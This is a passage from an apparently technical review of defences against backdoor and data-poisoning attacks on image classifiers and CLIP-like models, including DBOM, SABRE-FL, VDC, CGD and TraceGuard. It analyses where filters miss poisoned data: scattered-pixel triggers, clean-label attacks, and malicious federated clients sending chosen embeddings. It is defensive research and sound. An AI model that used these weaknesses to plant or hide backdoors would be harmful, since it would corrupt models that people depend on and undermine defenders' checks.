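| Held-out attack | CIFAR-10, follow-up | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | GTSRB, follow-up | GTSRB, ResNet-18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trojan watermark | 98.41% | 84.52% | 98.49% | 74.40% |
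| Trojan square | 98.62% | 75.40% | 97.41% | 87.52% |
| l2-inv | 88.40% | 53.42% | 74.20% | 52.75% |
| l0-inv | 98.05% | 51.17% | 79.98% | 69.29% |
| BadNets square | 83.24% | 50.00% | 69.13% | 50.01% |
| BadNets pixels | 63.03% | 54.29% | 59.71% | 50.02% |

Several ResNet-18 results are almost exactly 50%, which is what a network would score if it gave every image the same answer on a test set that is half clean and half backdoored. The test sets therefore seem to be balanced. If so, each accuracy in the table is the average of recall and the share of clean images that the detector passes, and it doesn't show how the errors divide between missed backdoored images and false alarms.

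The follow-up reports averages of 88.79% on CIFAR-10 and 79.15% on GTSRB. The six figures in each column average 88.29% and 79.82%, so the paper contains an error, but it is too small to affect the comparison with the first detector. The newer version gains 2 to 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and loses 6 to 7 on GTSRB. On scattered pixels, it gains about 4 points on CIFAR-10 and loses slightly less than 1 on GTSRB.

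The papers don't establish that per-image prompts help with everyday objects and hurt with traffic signs, because the follow-up also switched to a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, and to different learning rates (0.002 for the prompts and 0.0001 for the small network). It doesn't cite the first detector or include a comparison with it. The loss on GTSRB could come from the smaller encoder, from the small network fitting peculiarities of the five training attacks, or from something else. One run with δ set to zero would have distinguished these causes. The follow-up also gives no standard deviations, so a gain of 2 or 3 points could be partly luck.

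The two papers report the same baseline accuracies, so they probably used the same test images. That makes the averages comparable, though the reason for the difference is unknown.

### Why scattered pixels are hard to find

Both detectors are weakest on triggers made of scattered pixels, which can be effective in attacks. The benchmark study *TrojanZoo* (2020) found that most of the attacks it tested worked about as well with a single-pixel trigger as with larger ones. The attacks also tended to become more effective when the study placed a trigger's nine pixels at random instead of in a square.

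The same study noted that a single pixel of this kind often works on any picture given to a backdoored model, but not on pictures given to a clean one. The difficulty comes from this difference. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy note that small triggers can shift a poisoned CLIP's embedding far more than their size would suggest, but a detector built on a clean CLIP cannot rely on this effect.

CLIP's preprocessing enlarges a 32 × 32 picture to 224 × 224, so one original pixel becomes a soft dot about 7 pixels wide. The ViT-B/16 encoder then cuts the picture into 196 tiles of 16 × 16 pixels. If the trigger consists of four scattered pixels, each inside its own tile, it changes only four tiles, about 2% of the total. The encoder combines all the tiles into one embedding, though it doesn't weight them equally. It was trained to match pictures with captions, and captions hardly ever mention stray dots,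 so it probably learned to give such dots little weight.

A small square may cover no more tiles than this, but it has a recognizable shape. A white square on a road sign looks like a sticker, and captions mention things like stickers. Isolated dots look like sensor noise or texture, and Stein and colleagues also explain the poor result this way.

Along the direction w, a clean picture might have a value of −0.010, and a Trojan watermark might add 0.030, raising it to 0.020, well over the threshold. If scattered pixels add only 0.002, the picture ends up at −0.008 and passes as clean. Clean pictures also differ from one another along w, perhaps by 0.005 or more, so lowering the threshold to catch the pixels would also flag many clean pictures.

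The number of altered pixels cannot be the whole explanation, though. The l0-inv trigger also changes only a small fraction of the pixels, yet the follow-up's detector catches it 98.05% of the time on CIFAR-10, more often than the plainly visible BadNets square. The attacker computes the l0-inv pattern by optimisation, which may leave a more distinctive trace than dots at random positions, or the pattern may resemble something in the training set.

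### When the detector knows every trigger

A third paper from the same group makes it possible to distinguish triggers that leave no trace from triggers whose trace the detector has not learned to find. Stein, Mahyari and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense*, used the same two datasets and six triggers, but included all six in training. Their system, DBOM, identifies both the trigger in a picture and the object underneath it, for example "BadNets square" and "yield sign". With "no trigger" as a seventh option, there are 301 possible pairs on GTSRB and 70 on CIFAR-10.

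DBOM keeps CLIP frozen and trains several parts around it. One is a store of 20 learnable visual prompts, each with a key. DBOM retrieves the two prompts whose keys are closest to the picture's embedding, and training encourages one to represent the trigger and the other the object. Another part is a set of prompt vectors that shift with each picture, as in the follow-up detector. DBOM then picks the trigger-object pair that best matches the picture. In this paper, Stein and colleagues call a threat "unseen" when a known trigger appears on an object it was not paired with in training. If the yellow square appeared only on stop signs in training, a yield sign with the square counts as unseen.

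With the ViT-B/16 encoder, which the follow-up detector also uses, DBOM identified the right trigger in 98.63% of cases on GTSRB and 98.31% on CIFAR-10. If the seven options were equally common in the test, DBOM would have recognised at least 88% of the images with scattered pixels, even if all its errors were on those images. So scattered pixels leave a usable trace in a clean embedding. The trace is small, and it probably lies in a direction that a detector trained on the other five triggers doesn't learn to use.

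With this approach, the difficulty lies in the training examples rather than in CLIP. In these datasets, a defender with a frozen encoder can detect a trigger that is already in their library, even if it is a handful of dots, but detecting a new trigger depends on its resemblance to an old one. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that DBOM needs such a library and suggest extending it by retraining the visual prompts and the prompt adapter on a small number of examples, but someone still has to discover each new trigger first.

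DBOM depends less on a learned prompt than the first detector did. When Stein and colleagues replaced DBOM's learned prompt prefix with a fixed "a photo of", its accuracy in naming the trigger fell only from 98.80% to 97.74% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.04% to 97.76% on GTSRB. The first detector had nothing else to train, so it collapsed when the ablation removed its learned vectors, whereas DBOM has other trainable parts that can compensate. Evidently, something between the embedding and the decision must learn from examples of triggers, but it need not be the prompt.

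The group also tested DBOM as a filter for training sets in which 5%, 10% or 15% of the images were poisoned. On GTSRB with 5% of images poisoned, it reports 98.49% recall, 98.83% precision and 98.36% overall accuracy. These figures are inconsistent, because in a set of 10,000 images the recall and precision would mean about 14 errors, while the accuracy would mean 164. If the accuracy and recall are right, most of the errors were clean images that DBOM flagged, and its precision was about 76%.

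### How unfamiliar the sixth attack is

The most important claim in the two detector papers is that their detectors find unseen triggers. In each run, the detector is not trained on the sixth attack, but it has often been trained on a closely related one.

The Trojan square and the Trojan watermark come from the same work and the same procedure, and differ mainly in where the pattern goes and how transparent it is. The l0-inv and l2-inv triggers of Li and colleagues are also related, because one optimisation method produces both. So a detector tested on the Trojan watermark as an unseen attack has already trained on the Trojan square, and the same holds for l0-inv and l2-inv. The two BadNets triggers share a name but look quite different, since one is a compact square and the other is a scatter of dots. The follow-up does worst on these two attacks on both datasets.

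The ResNet-18 baseline supports this reading. It started with random weights, so it could learn about triggers only from the five training attacks. It reached 74% to 88% on the Trojan attacks and stayed near 50% on most of the rest. Its ability to recognise a Trojan trigger must have come from the other attacks in training, most likely from the sibling. CLIP evidently adds something, because the follow-up is far better than ResNet-18 on l2-inv and on the BadNets square. But scores of 97% and above on Trojan triggers are weak evidence that the detector would recognise a trigger unlike those in training. Leaving out both siblings at once or testing on another type of attack, such as warping, would be fairer.

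*One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking* (2022), a paper on model repair, had already used five of these six attacks on the same two datasets. It also used a blended trigger, a clean-label attack and WaNet's warping, all of which would have been convenient additions.

### What the baselines leave out

The abstract of Stein and colleagues' conference paper reports an advantage over the baselines of up to 30 percentage points. That is roughly the gap to the two weakest baselines, networks with three and six convolutional layers, which averaged about 57% on CIFAR-10 and 58% on GTSRB. The first detector leads ResNet-18, which scored 61.47% on CIFAR-10 and 64.00% on GTSRB, by 25 and 22 points.

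All three baselines were trained from scratch on tens of thousands of small images, while CLIP had already been trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The comparison therefore shows that a large pretrained encoder helps, which is useful but unsurprising. It cannot show whether prompt tuning is a good way to use one. The obvious baseline for that is an ordinary linear classifier on the same frozen embeddings. The formula for w shows that the first detector is also a linear classifier, but its direction must be the difference between two sentence embeddings. The experiments don't show whether a classifier free to choose any direction would do as well or better, or whether it would overfit more, which would make the restriction to sentences an advantage.

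A second omission matters more to someone who wants to use the detector: neither paper trains a classifier on the filtered data, so neither measures whether filtering prevents a backdoor. In the model-repair experiments just mentioned, poisoning 2,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images gave attack success rates of 97.90% to 100% for the five shared attacks. If a detector found 80% of the poisoned images, the remaining 500 would make up about 1% of the filtered set. Huang, Erfani and colleagues give 1% to 10% as typical for successful attacks on ordinary classifiers, so the backdoor might well survive. With 98% recall, only 50 would remain, or 0.1%, and many dirty-label attacks would probably fail. An average accuracy of 86% could go with either outcome, depending on the attack and on how many images the attacker poisoned.

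For screening incoming images, the measure that matters is recall on the trigger in question, because each missed image gives the attack a chance to succeed.

Stein and colleagues list several of these limits in the follow-up: an attacker who knows about the detector could design triggers that it classifies as clean, larger changes in the type of picture may require recalibration, and adding the same shift to all three prompt vectors can miss triggers spread over many pixels.

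### Finding poisoned clients through their embeddings

The two Stein detectors look for triggers designed to fool some other model. These triggers need not change CLIP's embedding much, and the detectors' errors come mainly from triggers that change it only slightly. *SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) applies the same basic idea to attacks that work only if the trigger changes CLIP's embedding.

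The setting is federated prompt learning, in which several participants, called clients, adapt CLIP to a shared task, such as recognising aircraft models, without sharing their images. Each client keeps CLIP frozen, tunes a few prompt vectors on its own data and sends only those vectors to a server. The server averages the vectors from all clients and returns the result, and the cycle repeats.

In the attack, a quarter of the clients are malicious. Each computes faint noise that pulls embeddings towards the attacker's target class, adds it to some of its training pictures, and labels those pictures as that class. Nobody changes the shared image encoder, so it stays clean and the noise has to work through it. Khan and colleagues based their defence on the idea that if the noise shifts an embedding enough to change the classification, a detector should be able to find the shift.

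Khan and colleagues' detector is a network with one hidden layer of 128 units that classifies an image as clean or poisoned from its CLIP embedding of 512 numbers. They trained it once, on embeddings of clean and noisy images from Caltech-101, a dataset of everyday objects. Its accuracy was above 90% on five other datasets of flowers, pets, textures, aircraft and food.

To use the detector, the server asks each client for the embeddings of its training pictures as well as its prompt vectors. It then ranks the clients by the share of their embeddings that the detector marks as poisoned. If the server assumes that m clients are malicious, it leaves out the m with the highest shares and averages the prompt vectors of the rest. Because the server excludes whole clients rather than single pictures, the detector can make a fair number of mistakes on single pictures without changing the ranking.

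The table gives the attack success rate with no defence, with SABRE-FL, and with FLAME, which is the strongest of four older defences on every dataset except pets. FLAME groups the clients' updates to find outliers, limits the size of the updates and adds noise.

| Dataset | No defence | FLAME | SABRE-FL | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, SABRE-FL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
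| Flowers | 41.7% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 77.9% | 76.6% |
| Pets | 16.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 94.2% | 94.5% |
| Textures | 34.8% | 8.7% | 6.8% | 65.6% | 64.9% |
| Aircraft | 93.9% | 16.4% | 7.6% | 32.8% | 32.1% |
| Food | 20.6% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 90.0% | 90.6% |

Unlike the Stein papers, this one measures how filtering affects the model. Filtering mostly removes the backdoor and hardly changes accuracy on clean pictures. Training the detector on flowers instead of Caltech-101 worked about equally well, reducing the attack success rate on aircraft from 91.5% to 0.2%.

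Khan and colleagues attribute this to a statistical signature of poisoned embeddings that does not depend on the dataset. Their experiments support that for one kind of trigger. They made the noise for the detector's training set with the same method that the malicious clients use, so the pictures change between training and test but the type of trigger doesn't. The Stein experiments varied the trigger, and accuracy depended heavily on which trigger the detector hadn't seen in training. Khan and colleagues also tried halving and doubling the strength of the noise, but that is a much smaller change than going from a watermark to scattered dots.

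The defence works less well when there are more clients or their data are less uniform. With 32 clients, the attack still succeeded 24.7% of the time on aircraft and 14.1% on textures, compared with 89.9% and 46.8% without a defence. SABRE-FL did worse when the clients had very different mixtures of classes. In the second most uneven arrangement, it reduced attack success on aircraft only from 86.7% to 83.9%. In the most uneven one, the attack succeeded more often with the defence (89.6%) than without it (81.3%).

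The ranking rule may be responsible. If the detector tends to flag clean pictures of one aircraft class as poisoned, an honest client that holds mostly that class will rank near the top. The server then excludes it and keeps a malicious client in its place, which raises the malicious share of the average. A malicious client could also cause this deliberately by sending embeddings of clean pictures, since it chooses which embeddings to send.

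## Checking training images against their labels and captions

A detector that examines only the image must have learned what triggers look like. A clean model can also check a training image against its label or caption. In the sticker attack, a picture of a stop sign is labelled "speed limit". A model that recognises stop signs can detect this mismatch without any information about yellow squares, and it can do so just as well if the trigger is a faint watermark or a slight warp.

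A dirty-label attack depends on a contradiction between picture and label, because the false label teaches the suspect model to link the trigger to the attacker's class. The picture usually stays recognisable because the attacker wants the trigger to be inconspicuous. This check can detect a clean-image attack just as well. A dishonest labeller who chooses which pictures to mislabel by the brightness of one corner leaves nothing odd in the pixels, but the labels are still wrong. In a clean-label attack, the yellow square sits on a speed-limit sign correctly labelled "speed limit", so the check finds no mismatch.

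The check also flags wrong labels caused by annotator mistakes and web-crawling errors, so one flagged example is weak evidence of an attack. Removing these mislabeled examples still usually improves a training set.

### A cut-off on similarity

The simplest check, CLIPScore filtering, needs only CLIP. It embeds each image and its caption, computes their cosine similarity, and discards pairs that score too low. Builders of web datasets use it to remove pairs whose captions have little to do with the images. LAION-400M, for example, was filtered with CLIP. If a dataset has class labels instead of captions, a sentence containing the label, such as "a photo of a stop sign", serves as the caption.

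*VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on poisoned datasets with a cut-off of 0.2. The check missed more than half of the poisoned examples on CIFAR-10 and more than nine in ten on a dataset of dog breeds.

A fixed cut-off ignores how well the other labels fit. In the first section's example, the picture of a stop sign had a similarity of 0.28 to its own sentence and 0.25 to the speed-limit sentence, so it passes easily with the false label "speed limit". A cut-off of 0.26 would catch it, but would also discard correctly labelled pictures that CLIP matches only loosely to their sentences, perhaps because the sign is small or half hidden. Mislabelled dog breeds are even harder to catch, because "a photo of a beagle" fits pictures of most dogs fairly well.

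### Questions generated from the label

VDC (Versatile Data Cleanser) uses a set of questions instead of the single comparison. It needs no training and no verified clean data.

VDC first uses a language model, GPT-3.5, to write questions about each label, worded so that the answer is "yes" if the label is right. The questions for "koala" include whether the animal is typically gray and whether it is known for climbing trees. VDC then adds two general requests from a fixed list, such as to describe the image briefly. Images from CIFAR-10 and the dog breeds get four label-specific questions each and ImageNet images get six, for totals of six and eight.

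InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images, then replies to all of them. For the label-specific questions, VDC searches the reply for "yes" or "no". For the general ones, GPT-3.5 decides whether the description and the label refer to the same object. The score of an image is the share of replies that fit its label:

s = (replies that fit the label) / (questions asked)

VDC removes the example if s is below 0.5.

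Suppose the stop sign with the yellow square has the label "speed limit". The four specific questions might be whether the picture shows a road sign, whether the sign has a number on it, whether it is rectangular, and whether it gives a maximum speed. InstructBLIP should answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the rest, and its two descriptions should mention a stop sign. Only one of the six replies then fits the label, so s = 0.17 and VDC removes the example. The yellow square affects the result only if InstructBLIP mistakes it for something else, such as a number.

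The first of these questions is nearly useless because the answer is yes for every class in the dataset. With three such questions, the stop sign would score 3/6 = 0.5 and be kept. Some of GPT-3.5's real questions have this weakness. For "gorilla", they include whether the animal is a primate and whether it is known for its intelligence, and the answer to both would also be yes for a chimpanzee.

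In ablations, Zhu and colleagues found that removing either kind of question made detection worse. The label-specific questions mattered slightly more, and asking more questions helped. When they replaced InstructBLIP with another model, Otter, recall stayed above 96% for every trigger they tried on CIFAR-10. The main drawback is the amount of computation. Screening the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 takes 300,000 replies from InstructBLIP and 100,000 judgements from GPT-3.5, while CLIP only needs to embed each image once, plus ten sentences in total.

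### Recall above 98% on three datasets

Zhu and colleagues tested VDC on CIFAR-10, 100 classes of ImageNet and ten breeds of dog, with 9% to 10% of the images poisoned. They used six triggers: a white square, a translucent cartoon, faint stripes, a logo-shaped Trojan pattern, noise that differs for every image, and WaNet's warping. The table gives averages over the six triggers.

| Dataset | VDC, recall | VDC, false positive rate | CLIP cut-off, recall | CLIP cut-off, false positive rate |
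| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.91% | 2.75% | 40.5% | 1.98% |
| ImageNet-100 | 99.94% | 1.55% | 78.5% | 1.84% |
| ImageNet-Dog | 98.68% | 4.12% | 8.4% | 3.23% |

The choice of trigger made almost no difference. On CIFAR-10, recall stayed between 99.84% and 99.96%, and the false positive rate was 2.75% for all six attacks. In the same tests STRIP, the detector that overlays images, found all the images with stripes but only 3.82% of the warped ones. Confusion training, the strongest competing method on CIFAR-10, reached 97.94% recall with only 0.48% false positives. But it needed a verified clean sample equal to 4% of the data, and on both ImageNet datasets it found none of the warped images.

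With a false positive rate of 2.75% on CIFAR-10, the filter removed about 1,250 clean images along with nearly all of the 4,500 poisoned ones, so its precision was 78%. When Zhu and colleagues poisoned a tenth as many images, recall and the false positive rate hardly changed, so precision fell to about 25%. Losing the clean images did little damage. At the higher poisoning rate, retraining on the filtered set lowered the average attack success rate from 98.00% to 1.63%, and accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 93.02% to 93.21%.

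The test behind the recall figures is narrower than it seems, because every attack targeted the first class in the dataset, which on CIFAR-10 is "airplane". The questions for all 4,500 poisoned examples were therefore about airplanes, and most of the other classes, such as cats and trucks, are easy to tell from airplanes.

In a second, more demanding experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave 40% of the images wrong labels, without any trigger, by moving each label to the next class in the list. VDC found 99.60% of the mislabelled images on CIFAR-10, 92.34% on ImageNet-100 and 91.97% on the dog images. These lower figures are probably a better guide to attacks with several targets or with targets that resemble other classes. They are also the paper's best evidence on clean-image attacks, which likewise produce unaltered pictures with false labels. On the dog images, the false positive rate was 7.90%,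 almost twice the rate in the backdoor tests, although the clean pictures came from the same dataset.

SIG, the attack with faint stripes, is known as a clean-label attack, but Zhu and colleagues also changed the labels when they used it. VDC's 99.84% recall on SIG therefore doesn't show that it can find clean-label attacks, and Zhu and colleagues write that the method is unsuitable for such attacks.

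VDC outperformed the CLIP filter most clearly on ImageNet-100, where it had higher recall and fewer false positives. On the other two datasets, the CLIP filter had fewer false positives, so a higher cut-off would have narrowed the gap in recall by an unknown amount. The filter also used only raw similarity, which is not the best way to use CLIP for this purpose.

Rui Huang and colleagues took up the idea of VDC in *MFBD* ("model-free backdoor defense"), published in *Neural Networks* in 2026. *TraceGuard*, by Li and colleagues, describes both MFBD and VDC as using pretrained vision-language models to find inconsistencies between images and their labels or captions. To the extent that MFBD relies on such inconsistencies, it should have the same difficulty with clean-label attacks.

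### Comparing a label with its rivals

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, get more out of CLIP by asking how well a label fits in comparison with the other labels. Their method, CGD, is a form of model repair, but it begins by sorting the training set. For an image x with label y, the score is

S = −log p(y | x)

where p is the probability that CLIP assigns to the label after the softmax over all classes. Xu and colleagues call this an entropy score, though they note that it isn't entropy in the usual sense. Unlike the entropy in STRIP, it depends only on the probability of the given label.

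If the yellow square lowers the stop sign's similarity to every sentence by 0.01, the probabilities stay as they were in the first section, 93.6% for "stop sign" and 4.7% for "speed limit", because they depend only on the gaps between the similarities. The picture scores −log 0.047 = 3.07 with the false label "speed limit", whereas it would score −log 0.936 = 0.07 with the correct one. The cut-off of 0.2 on raw similarity would have passed the picture with either label.

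Whether 3.07 is high depends on the dataset. CLIP often classifies German traffic signs with low confidence, so many correctly labelled ones could get a similar score. CGD therefore converts scores to percentile ranks. If the picture scores higher than 9,600 of 10,000 training images, its rank is 0.96.

CGD needs a second score to find clean-label attacks. It applies the same formula to the suspect model after five epochs (passes through the training data). A trigger is an easy shortcut, so the model soon becomes confident about images that contain it. Their scores drop early, which makes an unusually low second score suspicious. The early checkpoint probably matters because a model trained for longer becomes confident about most of its training images, with or without a trigger.

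The two scores behave differently in the main kinds of attack:

| Attack | Score under CLIP | Score under the suspect model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dirty-label | High, because the label is wrong | Low, because the trigger is easy to learn |
| Clean-label | Ordinary, because the label is right | Low |
| Clean-image | High | High, because no easy pattern explains the label |

As the last row shows, methods that look only for images the suspect model learns quickly will miss a clean-image attack. A clean model is therefore useful even to a defender who is willing to train the suspect model.

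With cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.1, the sorting rule is:

- An image goes into the triggered subset if its rank under CLIP is above 0.9 or its rank under the suspect model is below 0.1.
- It goes into the clean subset if its rank under CLIP is at most 0.8 and its rank under the suspect model is at least 0.2.
- Everything else stays in a mixed subset.

The mislabelled stop sign has a rank of 0.96 under CLIP, so it goes into the triggered subset whatever the suspect model's score. If its rank were 0.85 under CLIP and 0.5 under the suspect model, it would go into the mixed subset. If those ranks were 0.7 and 0.5, it would count as clean.

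The cut-offs apply to ranks, so they largely fix the sizes of the subsets in advance. The triggered subset always contains between 10% and 20% of the data, even if no images are poisoned. At the 5% poisoning rate that Xu and colleagues mostly used, at least half of the triggered subset must be clean. This is tolerable in CGD, which uses the subsets to retrain an existing model, but a defender who deleted the triggered subset would lose many clean images.

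Xu and colleagues also prove an idealised guarantee for the sorting, but it requires scores that don't depend on the examples being sorted. They acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover CGD in practice, because the suspect model was trained on those examples.

### Captions that fit their pictures

VDC and the CLIP score evaluate each image-label pair separately. An attacker who can write whole captions, rather than only pick a false class, can make every pair plausible. Shadowcast, for example, uses natural-looking pairs to teach a model to mistake one concept for another. In a test of five attacks with plausible captions, Li and colleagues found that image-caption similarity identified at most 13% of the poisoned examples at a 5% false positive rate.

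Their own filter, TraceGuard, compares examples across the whole dataset. The reasoning starts from what an attack has to do to the trained model. Let J measure how strongly the model shows the behaviour the attacker wants, and let κ be the smallest increase in J that counts as success. The poisoned examples make up a share ε of the data. They have certain patterns in common, such as a trigger or a repeated association, and I(z) is the combined influence on training of the examples with pattern z. To a first approximation, a successful attack satisfies

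ΔJ = R + ε Σ I(z) ≥ κ

where the sum runs over all the patterns and R covers whatever the approximation leaves out. If R is smaller in size than κ, then at least one pattern must have an influence of

I(z) ≥ (κ − |R|) / (ε × number of patterns)

For example, if κ − |R| = 0.3 and there are two patterns, a poisoned share of 5% requires an influence of at least 3, and a share of 1% requires at least 15. An attacker who plants fewer examples needs them to push more strongly in the same direction.

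Poisoned examples can implant a backdoor only if many of them share a pattern and their effects on the model's weights add up instead of cancelling out. Two examples reinforce each other when the model represents them similarly and both push its output in the same direction. An attacker can make each image plausibly match its label or caption without weakening this effect, so Li and colleagues think that comparing examples with each other is more promising than checking each image against its own text.

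The defender cannot measure the influence without training the model, so TraceGuard looks for traces of it in the embeddings of a frozen CLIP. The inequality does not involve those embeddings, and Li and colleagues present the link between the influence and the embeddings as a prediction to test.

### Neighbours and repeated phrases

TraceGuard computes six features for every example. Two of them measure neighbour support, which compares an example's caption with the captions of similar images:

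S(i) = (1/k) Σⱼ tᵢ · tⱼ

Here tᵢ is the normalised text embedding of example i, and the sum runs over the k examples whose images are closest to image i. TraceGuard uses k = 10. Suppose k = 3, and the stop sign with the yellow square has a caption about a speed-limit sign. Its nearest images show ordinary stop signs, whose captions might have similarities of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.65 to the false one, so S = 0.60. A correctly captioned stop sign might have a support of 0.85, so low support is suspicious. The second feature finds the k captions closest to caption i and averages the similarity of their images to image i.

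VDC and CGD use a model to check whether an image fits its label, so the model must have learned what the label means. Neighbour support also tests for a mismatch, but it checks whether similar images in the same dataset have similar captions. It may therefore work better for specialised classes that CLIP cannot name, provided that CLIP's embeddings still place similar images close together.

The other four features are:

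- Neighbour disagreement. From each example, TraceGuard moves to its image neighbours and then to their text neighbours, and repeats the trip in the opposite order. If image and caption belong to the same concept, both routes tend to reach the same examples. The feature measures how far apart the two sets of destinations are.
- Image-text support gap. The neighbours of an image might have an average image similarity of 0.90 to it but a caption similarity of only 0.60, a gap of 0.30. TraceGuard also computes the gap starting from the caption's neighbours and keeps the larger value.
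- Text-span frequency. A text span is a short piece of a caption. For each example, TraceGuard finds the span that occurs in the largest share of the dataset and records that share.
- Text-span erasure gain. TraceGuard deletes each span in turn and recalculates neighbour support. If deleting "speed limit" raises the stop sign's support from 0.60 to 0.80, the gain is 0.20. The feature keeps the largest gain.

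None of these features works against every attack. At a 5% false positive rate, neighbour disagreement found 90% of the poisoned examples in Shadowcast and 75% in MP-Nav, which also links one concept to another. Text-span frequency found all of the poisoned examples in an attack that uses an ordinary word as part of its trigger. The best feature against BadCLIP found only 28%. The text-span pattern was even reversed in Shadowcast and MP-Nav, where the poisoned captions contained rarer spans than the clean ones.

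Li and colleagues also weakened each of these attacks in two steps while keeping the number of poisoned examples constant. As the attacks became less effective, the features separated poisoned from clean examples less clearly, as their theory predicts. The test's design may partly explain this result, because they weakened most of the attacks by reducing the attacker's changes to each example, which would leave any sensitive detector with less to find. But not all measurements follow this pattern, since the similarity between image and caption showed little separation even when the attacks were at full strength.

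### How agreement sets the amount to remove

A filter also needs a rule for how many examples to remove. CGD sets a rough number in advance, while TraceGuard estimates it from how much different rankings of the same dataset agree.

It first turns each feature into a percentile, with the most suspicious examples at the top, and then combines the six percentiles into five rankings. The first ranking uses the geometric mean of the two neighbour-support percentiles, so an example ranks high only if its support is weak in both directions. The second takes the higher of the percentiles for erasure gain and span frequency, and the third takes the higher of those for erasure gain and the support gap. The fourth uses only neighbour disagreement, and the fifth takes the highest of all six percentiles.

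Each example then gets a count from 0 to 5, the number of rankings that place it in their top 10%. An ordinary photograph with an odd caption may rank high in one or two of them. TraceGuard expects poisoned examples to rank high in several. It picks one ranking as a base, normally the one whose top examples have the highest counts, and considers removing the top 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and so on, up to 70%. For each share p, the contrast c is the average count inside the set minus the average count outside it. TraceGuard chooses the share with the largest value of

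p × (c − 2)

among those with a contrast of at least 1. If none qualifies, it takes the top 1%. The following numbers are invented, but consistent with an average count of 0.5 over the whole dataset, which is what five rankings with a top tenth each produce.

| Share p | Average count inside | Average count outside | Contrast c | p × (c − 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 4.8 | 0.41 | 4.39 | 0.048 |
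| 5% | 4.5 | 0.29 | 4.21 | 0.111 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 0.22 | 2.78 | 0.078 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 0.15 | 1.75 | −0.050 |

The top 2% has the strongest contrast, but the top 5% is almost as distinct and covers more examples, so TraceGuard selects 5%. Selecting 10% would add many examples that look suspicious in only one or two rankings.

The formula also limits how much this step can remove. With an average count of 0.5, the contrast can exceed 2 only for sets smaller than a quarter of the dataset. TraceGuard will therefore rarely start with more than 20%, although its list of shares includes much larger ones.

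After selecting an initial set, TraceGuard looks for text spans that recur within it but are uncommon in the dataset. If many captions in the set contain the same unusual phrase, TraceGuard forms an alternative set from all the examples with that phrase, including those that ranked too low for the initial set. If no single phrase covers enough of the initial set, it can combine several rare phrases. If it finds no useful phrase, it checks whether the values of a feature drop sharply after a small group at the top, and if so, uses that group as the alternative. TraceGuard then removes the qualifying alternative with the strongest contrast, or the initial set if no alternative qualifies.

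### TraceGuard on nineteen attacks

Li and colleagues tested the TraceGuard filter on 19 attack configurations, which covered training CLIP-like models, fine-tuning models that write text about images, and two attacks on image encoders. On average, the filter removed 98.44% of the poisoned examples and 5.38% of the clean ones. It removed at least 90% of the poisoned examples in every configuration, and the share of clean examples it removed ranged from 0% to 16.17%.

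Some of these false positives follow from the list of shares. In the patch attack on Conceptual Captions, TraceGuard found every poisoned example and removed 4.53% of the clean ones. If it removed exactly 5% of the dataset, only about 0.5% of the dataset was poisoned, so about 90% of the removed examples were clean. Even a perfect ranking would have removed that many clean examples with a set of that size.

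Li and colleagues used the same settings for all 19 attacks, and used the true labels of the poisoned examples only to calculate the results. This rules out tuning the filter to each attack separately, but the filter could still have been tuned to the collection as a whole, so a test on attacks that its designers hadn't considered would be stronger evidence.

Li and colleagues also trained models on the filtered data. The attack then succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 of the 19 configurations, and at most 10% of the time in 17. In two of those 17, the success rate was only 0.02% and 4.4% before filtering. The changes in the patch attack's success rate are all multiples of either 12.5 or about 7.7 percentage points, which suggests that they measured it on as few as 8 and 13 test images.

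TraceGuard failed most clearly against ToxicTextCLIP, an attack that works through the captions. It removed 91.33% of the poisoned examples, but the remaining 9% or so were enough to sustain the attack, whose success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate run with a success rate of 81.16% before filtering, removing only the poisoned examples that TraceGuard had detected lowered the rate to 78.98%, while removing every poisoned example lowered it to 1.55%.

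### What happens when parts are missing

Li and colleagues tested five attacks with parts of TraceGuard switched off, training a new model each time. The table gives the attack success rates. The text-guided attack has an ordinary word in its trigger, and the concept-guided attack's trigger is something already visible in natural images. BadCLIP++ attacks CLIP-like models, and PoisonedEncoder attacks models trained on images alone.

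| Version | Text-guided | Concept-guided | BadCLIP++ | MP-Nav | PoisonedEncoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filtering | 31.14% | 68.30% | 91.40% | 94.33% | 100% |
| Full TraceGuard | 0.91% | 0.00% | 3.20% | 0.67% | 0.00% |
| Always remove 5% | 58.86% | 68.51% | 84.60% | 74.33% | 100% |
| Average of the six percentiles | 23.89% | 40.36% | 90.00% | 80.50% | 100% |
| No neighbour support | 34.27% | 72.55% | 88.80% | 95.00% | 100% |
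| No disagreement or gap | 79.60% | 49.22% | 88.20% | 93.33% | 100% |
| No text-span features | 49.63% | 66.68% | 89.20% | 90.33% | 100% |
| No check for sharp drops | 1.10% | 66.67% | 88.40% | 96.33% | 0.00% |

Averaging the six percentiles fails even though it removes as many examples as the full method, because four unremarkable features can hide two extreme ones. In the other rows, leaving out any one group of features restores most of the attacks almost to full strength. This supports the claim that the features complement one another, but it also suggests that the method needs every group to work. An attack that doesn't affect one group might weaken the method in a similar way.

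The figures for the text-guided attack are less reliable than the rest. Each comes from a single training run, and in repeated runs without filtering, the attack's success rate had a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points. This variation may be why some incomplete versions look worse than no filter.

Agreement among the rankings contributes less to detection than its place in the method suggests. On MP-Nav, the first draft contained only 5.0% of the poisoned examples and 20.1% of the clean ones, which is worse than choosing at random. The later steps raised recall to 100% and lowered the false positive rate to 4.4%. The table shows that the check for sharp drops was essential here. The first draft found 58.0% of the poisoned examples on BadCLIP++ and 25.6% on the text-guided attack, and the final sets contained all of them. The agreement count still matters in the later steps, because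 TraceGuard uses it to choose between the alternatives.

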